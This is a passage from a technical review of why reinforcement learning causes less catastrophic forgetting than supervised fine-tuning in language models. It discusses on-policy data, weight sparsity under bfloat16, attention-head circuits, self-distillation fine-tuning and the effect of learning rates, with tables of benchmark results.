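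GRPO doesn't scale its updates in this way, because it divides by the standard deviation. With four answers, the squared advantages add up to 4 whether one or two are correct. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its updates do shrink with the variance, but it forgot about as much as GRPO. Gradual scaling is therefore unlikely to be what protects old abilities.

The 2026 version of the paper makes a narrower claim, that RL skips a prompt when all the model's answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the reference answer. Lai and colleagues call this explanation empirically motivated and not proven. Their main supporting experiment tracked accuracy on easy and hard prompts from the new task, which doesn't measure forgetting. Before training on a task, they also tried discarding the prompts that the model never answered correctly. Forgetting rose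 from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although removing these prompts should have had little effect if RL mostly skips them. Some of them may have become solvable later in training.

Two ablations are evidence against the advantage estimate being the main reason reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 1–0 Reinforce, which calculates no relative advantage, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. Chen and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE also caused little forgetting in most runs.

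Even when every answer to a prompt is correct, these two methods still raise the probability of each answer the model gave. But if the model is always correct, these updates cancel on average, for the same reason as in the "cat" and "dog" example of replay. Updates on a teacher's answers cancel only if the teacher uses each wording as often as the model does. Much of what Lai and colleagues attribute to the advantage therefore follows from training on the model's own answers.

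### Jigsaw puzzles and the source of the answers

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the data by keeping SFT as the method and changing the answers. They chose a task that the models could not do, in which a photograph is cut into nine squares and shuffled, and the model has to give the order that restores it. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL both failed to solve any of the test puzzles.

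The team trained the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions. With GRPO, the model earned partial reward for each correctly placed square, so it could learn before it had solved a whole puzzle. After 27,360 training steps, the 7B model solved 75% of the puzzles. SFT needed between 400 and 4,100 steps to reach a similar score, depending on which of three sets of answers it used:

- The correct order alone
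- The correct order with reasoning written by GPT-4o, which had seen the solution
- Correct answers, with reasoning, from the model that GRPO had trained

They repeated the experiment with mathematics problems and the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows scores in percent for the 7B models.

| | Base model | RL | SFT, answers only | SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | SFT, RL model's answers |
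|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New task: jigsaw puzzles** | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Locating objects (RefCOCO) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| Reading documents (DocVQA) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |
| **New task: mathematics** | 32.1 | 49.3 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 53.4 |
| Older mathematics test (MATH-500) | 66.6 | 64.8 | 26.4 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
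| Instruction following (IFEval) | 80.6 | 80.5 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 80.0 |

The mathematics result is the clearest. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning and SFT on the RL model's answers both ran for 2,140 steps, but the first lowered the IFEval score by 16.2 points and the second by 0.6. The model trained on the RL model's answers also learned more of the new task. Neither run used a reward or an advantage, so the difference must come from the examples.

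On the puzzles, the training examples explain most of the difference between SFT and RL. SFT on the RL model's answers still lost 8.6 points at locating objects, compared with 0.6 for RL. The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the RL run, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

The largest losses partly reflect a change in format. After training on answers alone, the model, when asked to locate an object, often gave a bare list of numbers, as if solving a puzzle, instead of the labelled coordinates the test expected. Such an answer would fail even if the model could still locate the object.

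An RL model can produce suitable examples early in its training. In another experiment, the team stopped GRPO after one pass through the data, when the model solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They added the correct order to the end of its reasoning and used the result for SFT. The model trained on these examples solved about as many puzzles as the others and kept about as much of its old performance as the one trained on the finished RL model's answers. Most of the reasoning had originally led to a wrong order, so its wording seems to have mattered more than its quality.

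To explain why the source of the answers matters, Zhang and colleagues calculate how one training step on an example u changes the model's probability for an old answer v. With a learning rate η, the change is approximately:

$$\Delta\log\pi(v)\;\approx\;\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi(u),\,\nabla\log\pi(v)\big\rangle$$

The brackets stand for the dot product of the two gradients, the directions of weight change that would make u and v more likely. The product is the same in either order, so if learning v once made u more likely, learning u now should make v more likely too. The RL model's answers were already fairly likely under the base model, unlike GPT-4o's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues infer that earlier training on old material had made the RL model's answers more likely, and that training on those answers should therefore make the old material more likely.

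A simpler explanation may be that probable text changes a model less, since SFT raises a token's score by less if the token is already likely. But smaller updates would not explain the team's finding that training on the RL model's answers made text representing the 3B model's old knowledge more probable, whereas training on GPT-4o's reasoning made the same text less probable.

The symmetry argument also assumes that the relation between old and new examples has not changed since pretraining, and an answer may be probable for reasons other than the ability at risk. The team's estimate of how strongly examples interfere did not always rank the datasets correctly. For the 3B model, the estimate was generally lower for GPT-4o's reasoning than for the RL model's answers, even though GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting.

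### A teacher's preferred wording

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, the classification study that grew out of ParityMNIST, is another of these data-based accounts. In its simple model, a teacher who prefers one correct wording can cause errors on old tasks. Its formulas also show how far it is true that RL stops updating once it has nothing to learn.

Let P be the probability that the model gives an answer with the right meaning. For the same model and prompt, Liang and colleagues prove that the part of the update concerned with meaning has these sizes, apart from a shared factor:

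$$\text{SFT: } 1-P\qquad\qquad \text{RL: } P(1-P)$$

P(1 − P) is the variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0, so the scaling that Lai and colleagues originally proposed does occur here. However, the SFT update also shrinks as the model improves. At P = 0.99, the SFT update has size 0.01 and the RL update 0.0099, so SFT changes the meaning of the model's answers on a mastered task barely more than RL does. But SFT continues to change the model's wording until it uses each wording as often as the teacher does, even if every answer is already correct.

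Liang and colleagues simulated this model on eight tasks in sequence, with six wordings for each of two meanings. When they averaged each update over many prompts, RL caused no forgetting at any learning rate, while SFT caused some at every rate. The difference disappeared when the teachers had no preferred wording. With updates from single prompts, RL also made errors, but fewer than SFT at the same learning rate.

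The jigsaw results fit this account fairly well. The model that answered with a list of numbers had carried a preferred answer format over to an old task with similar prompts. The RL model's reasoning stayed closer to the base model's wording, so it had less new style to learn.

Longer SFT usually makes a language model forget more, contrary to the theory's prediction that SFT's errors disappear if training continues for long enough in small steps. The simulations also use a single layer of weights and one-token answers, so they cannot show how much of the forgetting in a real model comes from style.

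### Sparse weight changes and bfloat16

RL could also protect old abilities by leaving most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of training. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. They counted preference methods such as direct preference optimisation as RL, although these do not need to sample new answers during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its original weights after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

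The changed weights were spread across nearly all of the model's matrices. To test whether the other weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs and did slightly better on average. They suggested that RL may preserve old abilities because it updates far fewer weights.

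They attributed the sparsity to training on data that resembles the model's own answers. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues replied that the sparsity came from bfloat16, a number format that stores each weight with only two or three significant digits. If an update is too small to reach the next number the format can represent, the weight stays the same. When they repeated the training in float32, which is far more precise, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically. RL's performance therefore does not depend on leaving most weights untouched.

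The later paper *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) examined single steps of GRPO on five models. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value afterwards, because bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, or 26 times the size of a typical update at the paper's learning rate of 0.000003.

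Training programs often keep a float32 copy of the weights, where these small changes add up until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes updates that are nearly dense in float32 but about 99% sparse in bfloat16.

Miahi and Belilovsky also tested whether sparsity depends on how recently the model generated its training answers. Even when it generated new answers only every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the weights looked unchanged after each step. They identify the learning rate as the main influence on sparsity, because it determines how many updates are large enough to see. Mukherjee and colleagues included models from other developers in their comparison, so differences in learning rate may have contributed to the apparent effect of the data.

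Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Path Not Taken* that sparsity is a surface effect, and found that it largely disappeared at a higher learning rate. But they argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because RL repeatedly changes the same parts of a model. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For any two runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one layer, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, while chance would give 0.37 to 0.47.

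Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap, since the smallest weights have the lowest thresholds and are the same in every run. Zhu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on counting changed weights. Every weight matrix has principal directions, along which it amplifies its input most. SFT rotated these directions considerably, while RL mostly left them in place. RL learned poorly when the team restricted it to the weights most involved in the principal directions, but closely followed an ordinary run when they restricted it to other, smaller weights.

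This makes it plausible that RL disturbs a model's existing structure less than SFT does. The difference does not yet explain forgetting, because the SFT and RL models also differed in their data and probably in their learning rates. In the MIT team's image network, measures of weight change also predicted forgetting much less accurately than KL did.

### Circuits of attention heads

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether RL preserves more of a model's circuits than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and examined its 576 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

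To find a circuit, they used pairs of chemistry prompts with different correct answers. Suppose the answer to the original prompt is A, and swapping the options makes it C. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head. They then run the original prompt again, but replace some heads' outputs with those from the altered prompt. For head h, the output becomes:

$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}}+m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

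The number m_h, called a mask, lies between 0 and 1. A search adjusts all the masks to make the model answer C, with a penalty on their sum to keep the number of heads used as small as possible. During the search, the masks move towards 0 or 1, and the heads whose masks end near 1 form the circuit.

The team ran this search separately on the base, SFT and RL models. They call a head vulnerable if its mask is lower in the SFT model than in the RL model by more than a set margin. This definition picks out only heads that fared worse under SFT, so the number of vulnerable heads cannot by itself show which method did more damage. The overlap with the base model's circuit is a fairer measure:

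| | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the base circuit's heads still in use | 100% | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected if the heads were chosen at random | | 46% | 51% |

The last row follows from the sizes of the circuits. Each circuit contains about half of all the heads, so even unrelated circuits would overlap a great deal. SFT's overlap is only 6 points above chance, while RL's is 17 points above. The RL model may well have kept more of the circuit, but both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits from two searches of the same unchanged model would overlap.

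Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the RL model kept more of its performance on prior tasks despite a larger KL(base ‖ tuned). They take this to suggest that preserved circuits may explain retention better than KL does. However, their methods section defines this KL on prompts from the older tests, whereas the MIT team's predictor uses prompts from the new task. The paper gives no KL values or scores on the older tests, so readers cannot judge how much KL or retention differed.

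The paper also seems inconsistent about which model RL training started from. The methods section describes the RL model as the SFT model after further training with RL. If so, a larger KL from the base model is unsurprising, and the higher overlap would mean that RL had restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. But the training curves for both methods start from the complete base circuit, as if they were separate runs.

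The circuit also comes from chemistry questions, which are close to the new task. A model could change how it answers those without losing its ability to write code or follow instructions. The study used one model and one training task, with no repeated runs, so the idea that preserved circuits reduce forgetting remains a hypothesis. A stronger test would be to find the circuits behind the older abilities, restore the original behaviour of the heads that SFT had changed, and check whether those abilities returned.

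## Supervised fine-tuning at lower learning rates

In most comparisons where SFT forgot more than RL, it is unclear whether SFT used a good learning rate. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues reran SFT with lower learning rates and smaller batches in settings where other teams had reported severe forgetting. Most of the forgetting disappeared, and most of the new-task gain remained. They mainly compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting.

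### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a way to score answers, but many developers have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the MIT study, proposed SDFT as a way to train on-policy from such examples.

The method uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees the question and the example answer, with an instruction to write a response of its own. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's:

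$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the question, c is the example answer, y_{<t} is the part of the answer the student has already written, and π_T is the teacher. The student therefore never has to reproduce the example word for word.

The loss above is a forward KL with the teacher as the target. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with the reverse KL but found that the forward KL worked better. SFT also minimises a forward KL, so SDFT's low forgetting is further evidence that the direction of the divergence is not what protects old abilities.

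After each step, the teacher's weights move a small fraction α of the way toward the student's. With α at 0.01, the original weights still make up about 37% of the teacher's weights after 100 steps. Keeping the teacher frozen gave worse results, and replacing it with a copy of the current student at every step made training unstable.

SDFT works only if the teacher is good. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and, as the teacher, all of them when it saw the example answer. A manual check of 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces found every one valid, so it was not simply copying the answer. The teacher was also closer to the base model than an SFT model was, with a KL(teacher ‖ base) of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the SFT model.

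The table shows the original results in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The prior-task drop is the average over the same six tests as in the MIT study.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (chemistry questions) | 34.1 | 12.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Tool use | 20.3 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 0.1 |
| Medical questions | 5.4 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

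Models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot much less on all three tasks, but the team estimates that SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the science task, SDFT scored below SFT with a 3B model, but four points above it with a 7B model and seven points above it with a 14B model.

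For every method, Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes and reported the run that did best on the new task, regardless of its scores on the older tests.

### The same tasks at gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues reran the tool-use experiment. Their two SFT settings scored 1.03 points apart on the new task and 9.27 points apart on the older tests. The table also includes SDFT and shows scores in percent, averaged over three runs.

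| | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Six older tests | IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| SFT, gentler | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so a difference of 1.03 points is one question. The harsher SFT run answered one more question correctly but lost 30 points on IFEval.

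The grid that Shenfeld and colleagues searched included the lower learning rate. The forgetting they reported for SFT may therefore come less from the settings they tried than from selecting runs without considering the older tests. This probably does not explain all of the forgetting, because Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing its full extent even when they selected runs only by new-task performance.

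The same change worked when a model learned two tasks in a row. When the learning rate was 0.00005 for both tasks, SFT on tool use erased much of what the model had just learned about chemistry. Lowering the rate to 0.00001 and using smaller batches in the tool-use phase preserved the model's chemistry knowledge and general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the Princeton experiments with the released data. Their first SFT setting follows the Princeton team's training script, and the second, gentler one changes only the learning rate and batch size. The table gives gains and drops in percentage points. A negative drop means the average score rose.

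| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Gentler SFT gain | Gentler SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

On MMLU, SFT at lower learning rates taught the models more and caused less forgetting, so the original setting was a poor choice. With the 8B model, it matched GRPO and caused no forgetting. GRPO still learned more and forgot less when the 1B model was trained on MMLU, and it learned three points more when the 8B model was trained on IFEval. GRPO was run at only one setting in each case, so tuning might have improved its results too.

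### Choosing a setting by gain and retention

For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues replaced the usual selection rule with one that counts both measures equally. For a method A with settings λ, they maximise:

$$U(A,\lambda)=\text{new-task gain}-\text{prior-task drop}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs with seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and three batch sizes, which gave 21 settings for SFT. SDFT had 42 because they also tried two values of α. The new tasks were science, tool use and US bar exam questions. The prior-task drop is the average over nine abilities, including mathematics and two safety tests from the Princeton study. They chose the setting using one part of each test and reported scores on the rest, except for the tool-use test, which was too small to divide.

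| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar-exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT nearly tie on tool use and on science, where SDFT's U is 33.8 and SFT's is 33.2. SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam, with 21.3 against 13.4. Many of the bar-exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains there partly reflect memorisation. The 14B version of the model showed a similar pattern.

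On the science task, selecting by new-task performance alone would have raised SFT's new-task score by another 2.2 points and lowered its score on the older tests by another 7.1. The selection rule also matters for SDFT. On the bar exam, selecting the same way would have raised its new-task score by 0.1 points and lowered its score on the older tests by 3.1.

Some developers will prefer to set a limit on forgetting and then get the largest gain they can within it. For them, SDFT's advantage over SFT depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of two points on the bar-exam task, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT 8.6, a difference of about one standard deviation. With a limit of three points, SFT still gained 7.3 but SDFT gained 18.5.

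Forgetting increased with the learning rate under both methods, but more gradually under SDFT. On all three tasks, the gap between the learning rate at which the drop exceeded 2 points and the rate at which it exceeded 12 was wider for SDFT. A poorly chosen learning rate therefore does less damage with SDFT, which matters to a developer who can do only a few training runs.

Smaller batches helped because the number of epochs was fixed, so a batch size of 16 gave four times as many updates as a batch size of 64. At learning rates below the point where forgetting became severe, models trained with smaller batches generally learned as much or more and did not forget more. A third epoch at a low rate helped a little, but less than using a higher rate.

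Testing nine abilities after every run takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for ways to do less of it. They used the science task to pick three tests, MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest. On the other two tasks, these three led to the same choices as testing all nine abilities. They also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then lowers the rate if the drop exceeds two points and raises it otherwise. For SFT, this search tested 4 of the 21 settings. It found the best setting for science and tool use, but the one it found for the bar exam had a U 2.7 points below the best.

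### Losses in written answers

Abilities differ widely around the average drop. The table shows percentage scores after training on the bar exam, using the settings the joint rule selected.

| Test | Base model | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.3 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
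| Code | 60.1 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 72.3 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, where the model chooses among fixed options, barely changed. Scores on tests that require a written answer fell much further. At the highest learning rate, they dropped by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method, compared with 3 to 8 points on the fixed-option tests.

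This pattern would make sense if fine-tuning mostly changed how the model writes and left its knowledge in place. But the two groups test different abilities, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is correct. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats.

SDFT protected mathematics well, and MATH alone accounts for about 40% of its advantage over SFT on the older tests. It did not protect instruction following, where both methods lost about 23 points.

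Even on science, where the average drops were small, IFEval scores fell substantially. SFT's average fell by only 1.4 points, but its IFEval score fell by 9 while its coding score rose by nearly 6. SDFT's IFEval score fell by more than 15. Because the rule averages nine abilities, an 18-point loss in one lowers U by only two points. A developer whose customers rely on one ability should give it more weight or set a separate limit for it.

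### How far the challenge reaches

These results refute the claim that SFT must forget badly because its data are off-policy. They are much weaker evidence about whether RL still has an advantage, because the full sweep covered only SFT and SDFT, and GRPO was not tuned in the four comparisons that included it.

The MIT study is harder to explain away than the Princeton one because the MIT team also searched a range of settings. That range includes the setting that the joint rule chose for SFT on science, a learning rate of 0.00003 with a batch size of 16, so too narrow a search can't explain why the team found more forgetting on the same chemistry questions.

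The two sets of results may be more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Like the MIT team, Joshi and colleagues found that forgetting rose steeply in the final stretch of learning chemistry, where a gain of 2.2 points came with a loss of 7.1 points on other tasks. They recommend stopping before that stretch, while the MIT team emphasised that RL could keep improving on the new task with little forgetting. The studies also used different models, with a 3B model in the main MIT experiments. Adding tuned RL runs to the new sweep would show how much of RL's advantage remains.

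Joshi and colleagues also did not measure KL from the base model in the new experiments. They looked for a warning sign of severe forgetting that would not require testing old abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and the size of the weight changes, measured in several ways, but neither distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that did not. The weight result agrees with the MIT team's result on an image network. Measuring KL on these runs would be an excellent test of the MIT team's predictor, because many of the runs had nearly equal gains on the new task but very different drops in old abilities.

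SDFT may also have an advantage over SFT that tuning SFT's learning rate can't remove. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical examples that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by almost a third. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, since the teacher still reasoned in its usual way. A lower learning rate might have reduced the damage from SFT, but the examples would still have taught the model to skip its reasoning.

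*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical argument on the same side. It represents reasoning as paths through a graph, where self-distillation changes only a few points while SFT forces the student onto the teacher's path. It proves that SFT drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero when they conflict with the new task. This describes what happens as training continues, but a developer can stop much earlier, once the model has learned the new task. The retuned SFT runs show that the model may have lost very little by then.

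### A second test on medical calculations

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the effect of the learning rate a year earlier in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained three small chat models on MedCalc, about 10,000 problems in which a model calculates a clinical score from a patient's notes. The table shows accuracy in percent at two learning rates. "General" is the average accuracy on IFEval, school mathematics problems and a coding test.

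| Model | MedCalc at 0.000001 | General at 0.000001 | MedCalc at 0.000005 | General at 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 78.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| **Average** | **53.4** | **69.2** | **55.8** | **38.1** |

The higher learning rate improved the average MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered the general score by 31.2. Gemma scored worse on both at the higher rate. Qwen2.5-3B gained five points on MedCalc from the higher rate, so the lower rate can reduce MedCalc performance for some models.

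No single learning rate is safe in every setting. The rate of 0.000005 that did so much damage on MedCalc was the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and their 7B model tolerated a rate six times as high on a science task. MedCalc has nearly four times as many training examples as the science task, and the models trained on it were smaller. Either difference could lower the safe rate.

Lin and colleagues support their results with a bound on forgetting. Suppose training must improve the model's loss on the new data by a fixed amount Δ, in steps of size λ. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on general data is at most:

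$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the second term but not the first, so it tightens the bound only up to a point. The bound also describes the worst case and doesn't predict how much a model will actually forget.

Both constants grow with the size of the updates on "hard" tokens, those to which the model gave a low probability. Tokens are usually hard because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or the style is unfamiliar. The largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of hard tokens per example, so a quarter as many hard tokens would allow steps twice as large. This agrees with a second experiment, on matching products to shopping searches, in which models trained to output only a label tolerated a higher learning rate than models also trained to write out the reasoning.

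The team therefore proposed giving hard tokens less weight in the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, its weight is p^(1/τ), with a minimum of 0.01. When τ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 90% has a weight of 0.81 and one with a probability of 10% has a weight of 0.01. At the higher learning rate, this raised the general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate did much better, with a general score of 69.2 and a 2.4-point drop on MedCalc.

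### Why larger steps forget more

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on conversations from Anthropic, at several constant learning rates. They compared models at the same training loss to rule out the possibility that a low learning rate reduces forgetting only because the model has learned less. At any given training loss, the models fine-tuned at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

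Two models can fit the new data equally well but forget very different amounts, which may be why Joshi and colleagues could not use the new-task loss as a warning sign of forgetting.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the main directions of a model's internal representations. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated these directions further. Most of the difference arose early in training, so the team examined the first 100 steps. Along a single step, the rotation grew in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell more and more slowly.

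Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 3 units and rotates the representations by 6 degrees. A half step rotates them by 3 degrees but lowers the loss by 2 units, because most of the reduction comes from the first half of the step. Lowering the loss by 6 units then takes either two full steps, which rotate the representations by 12 degrees, or three half steps, which rotate them by 9. Smaller steps take longer but rotate the representations less for the same reduction in loss.

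How large a step is too large depends on the model's sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. The simplest case is a single weight w with the loss ½sw², where s is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η gives:

$$w_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta s)\,w$$

The weight approaches its best value of zero only if the sharpness s is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5 if the sharpness is 15, so it shrinks in magnitude, and by −1.5 if the sharpness is 25, so it grows. A step size that works for a flatter model can therefore be too large for a sharper one. Rofin and colleagues found that starting from sharper models at a fixed fine-tuning learning rate had an effect similar to raising the rate.

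These experiments used models with up to 3 billion weights and measured how well the models fitted their training data, not how well they performed on new examples. The results explain why the learning rate affects forgetting, but a developer can't use them to determine which rate gives the best balance.

### Models that have had too much pretraining

Sharpness also connects forgetting to the finding that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. They call this catastrophic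 overtraining, and did not find it in a 7B model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same trend. Extra pretraining therefore makes a model both better and more fragile, and past some point the fragility outweighs the improvement. A lower fine-tuning rate could delay that point, though sometimes the model learned less of the new task.

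Rofin and colleagues attribute much of this fragility to developers' usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit of 2/η and lets the model become sharper. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

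The timing suggests that the lower rate caused the forgetting but doesn't prove it, and the lower rate is unlikely to be the only cause. In the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, every model's learning rate fell to zero by the end of pretraining, yet the models trained on more tokens were more fragile. Limited capacity may also contribute in such small models. Marek and colleagues found that it restricts what replay can do.

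If lowering the learning rate during pretraining is part of the problem, developers could keep it constant instead. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this after a short warm-up and found that models with 1 and 8 billion weights performed better after SFT than models pretrained with decay. But most developers who fine-tune a model cannot control how it was pretrained, so they can only choose a lower fine-tuning rate and check the older abilities before deciding which run to keep.
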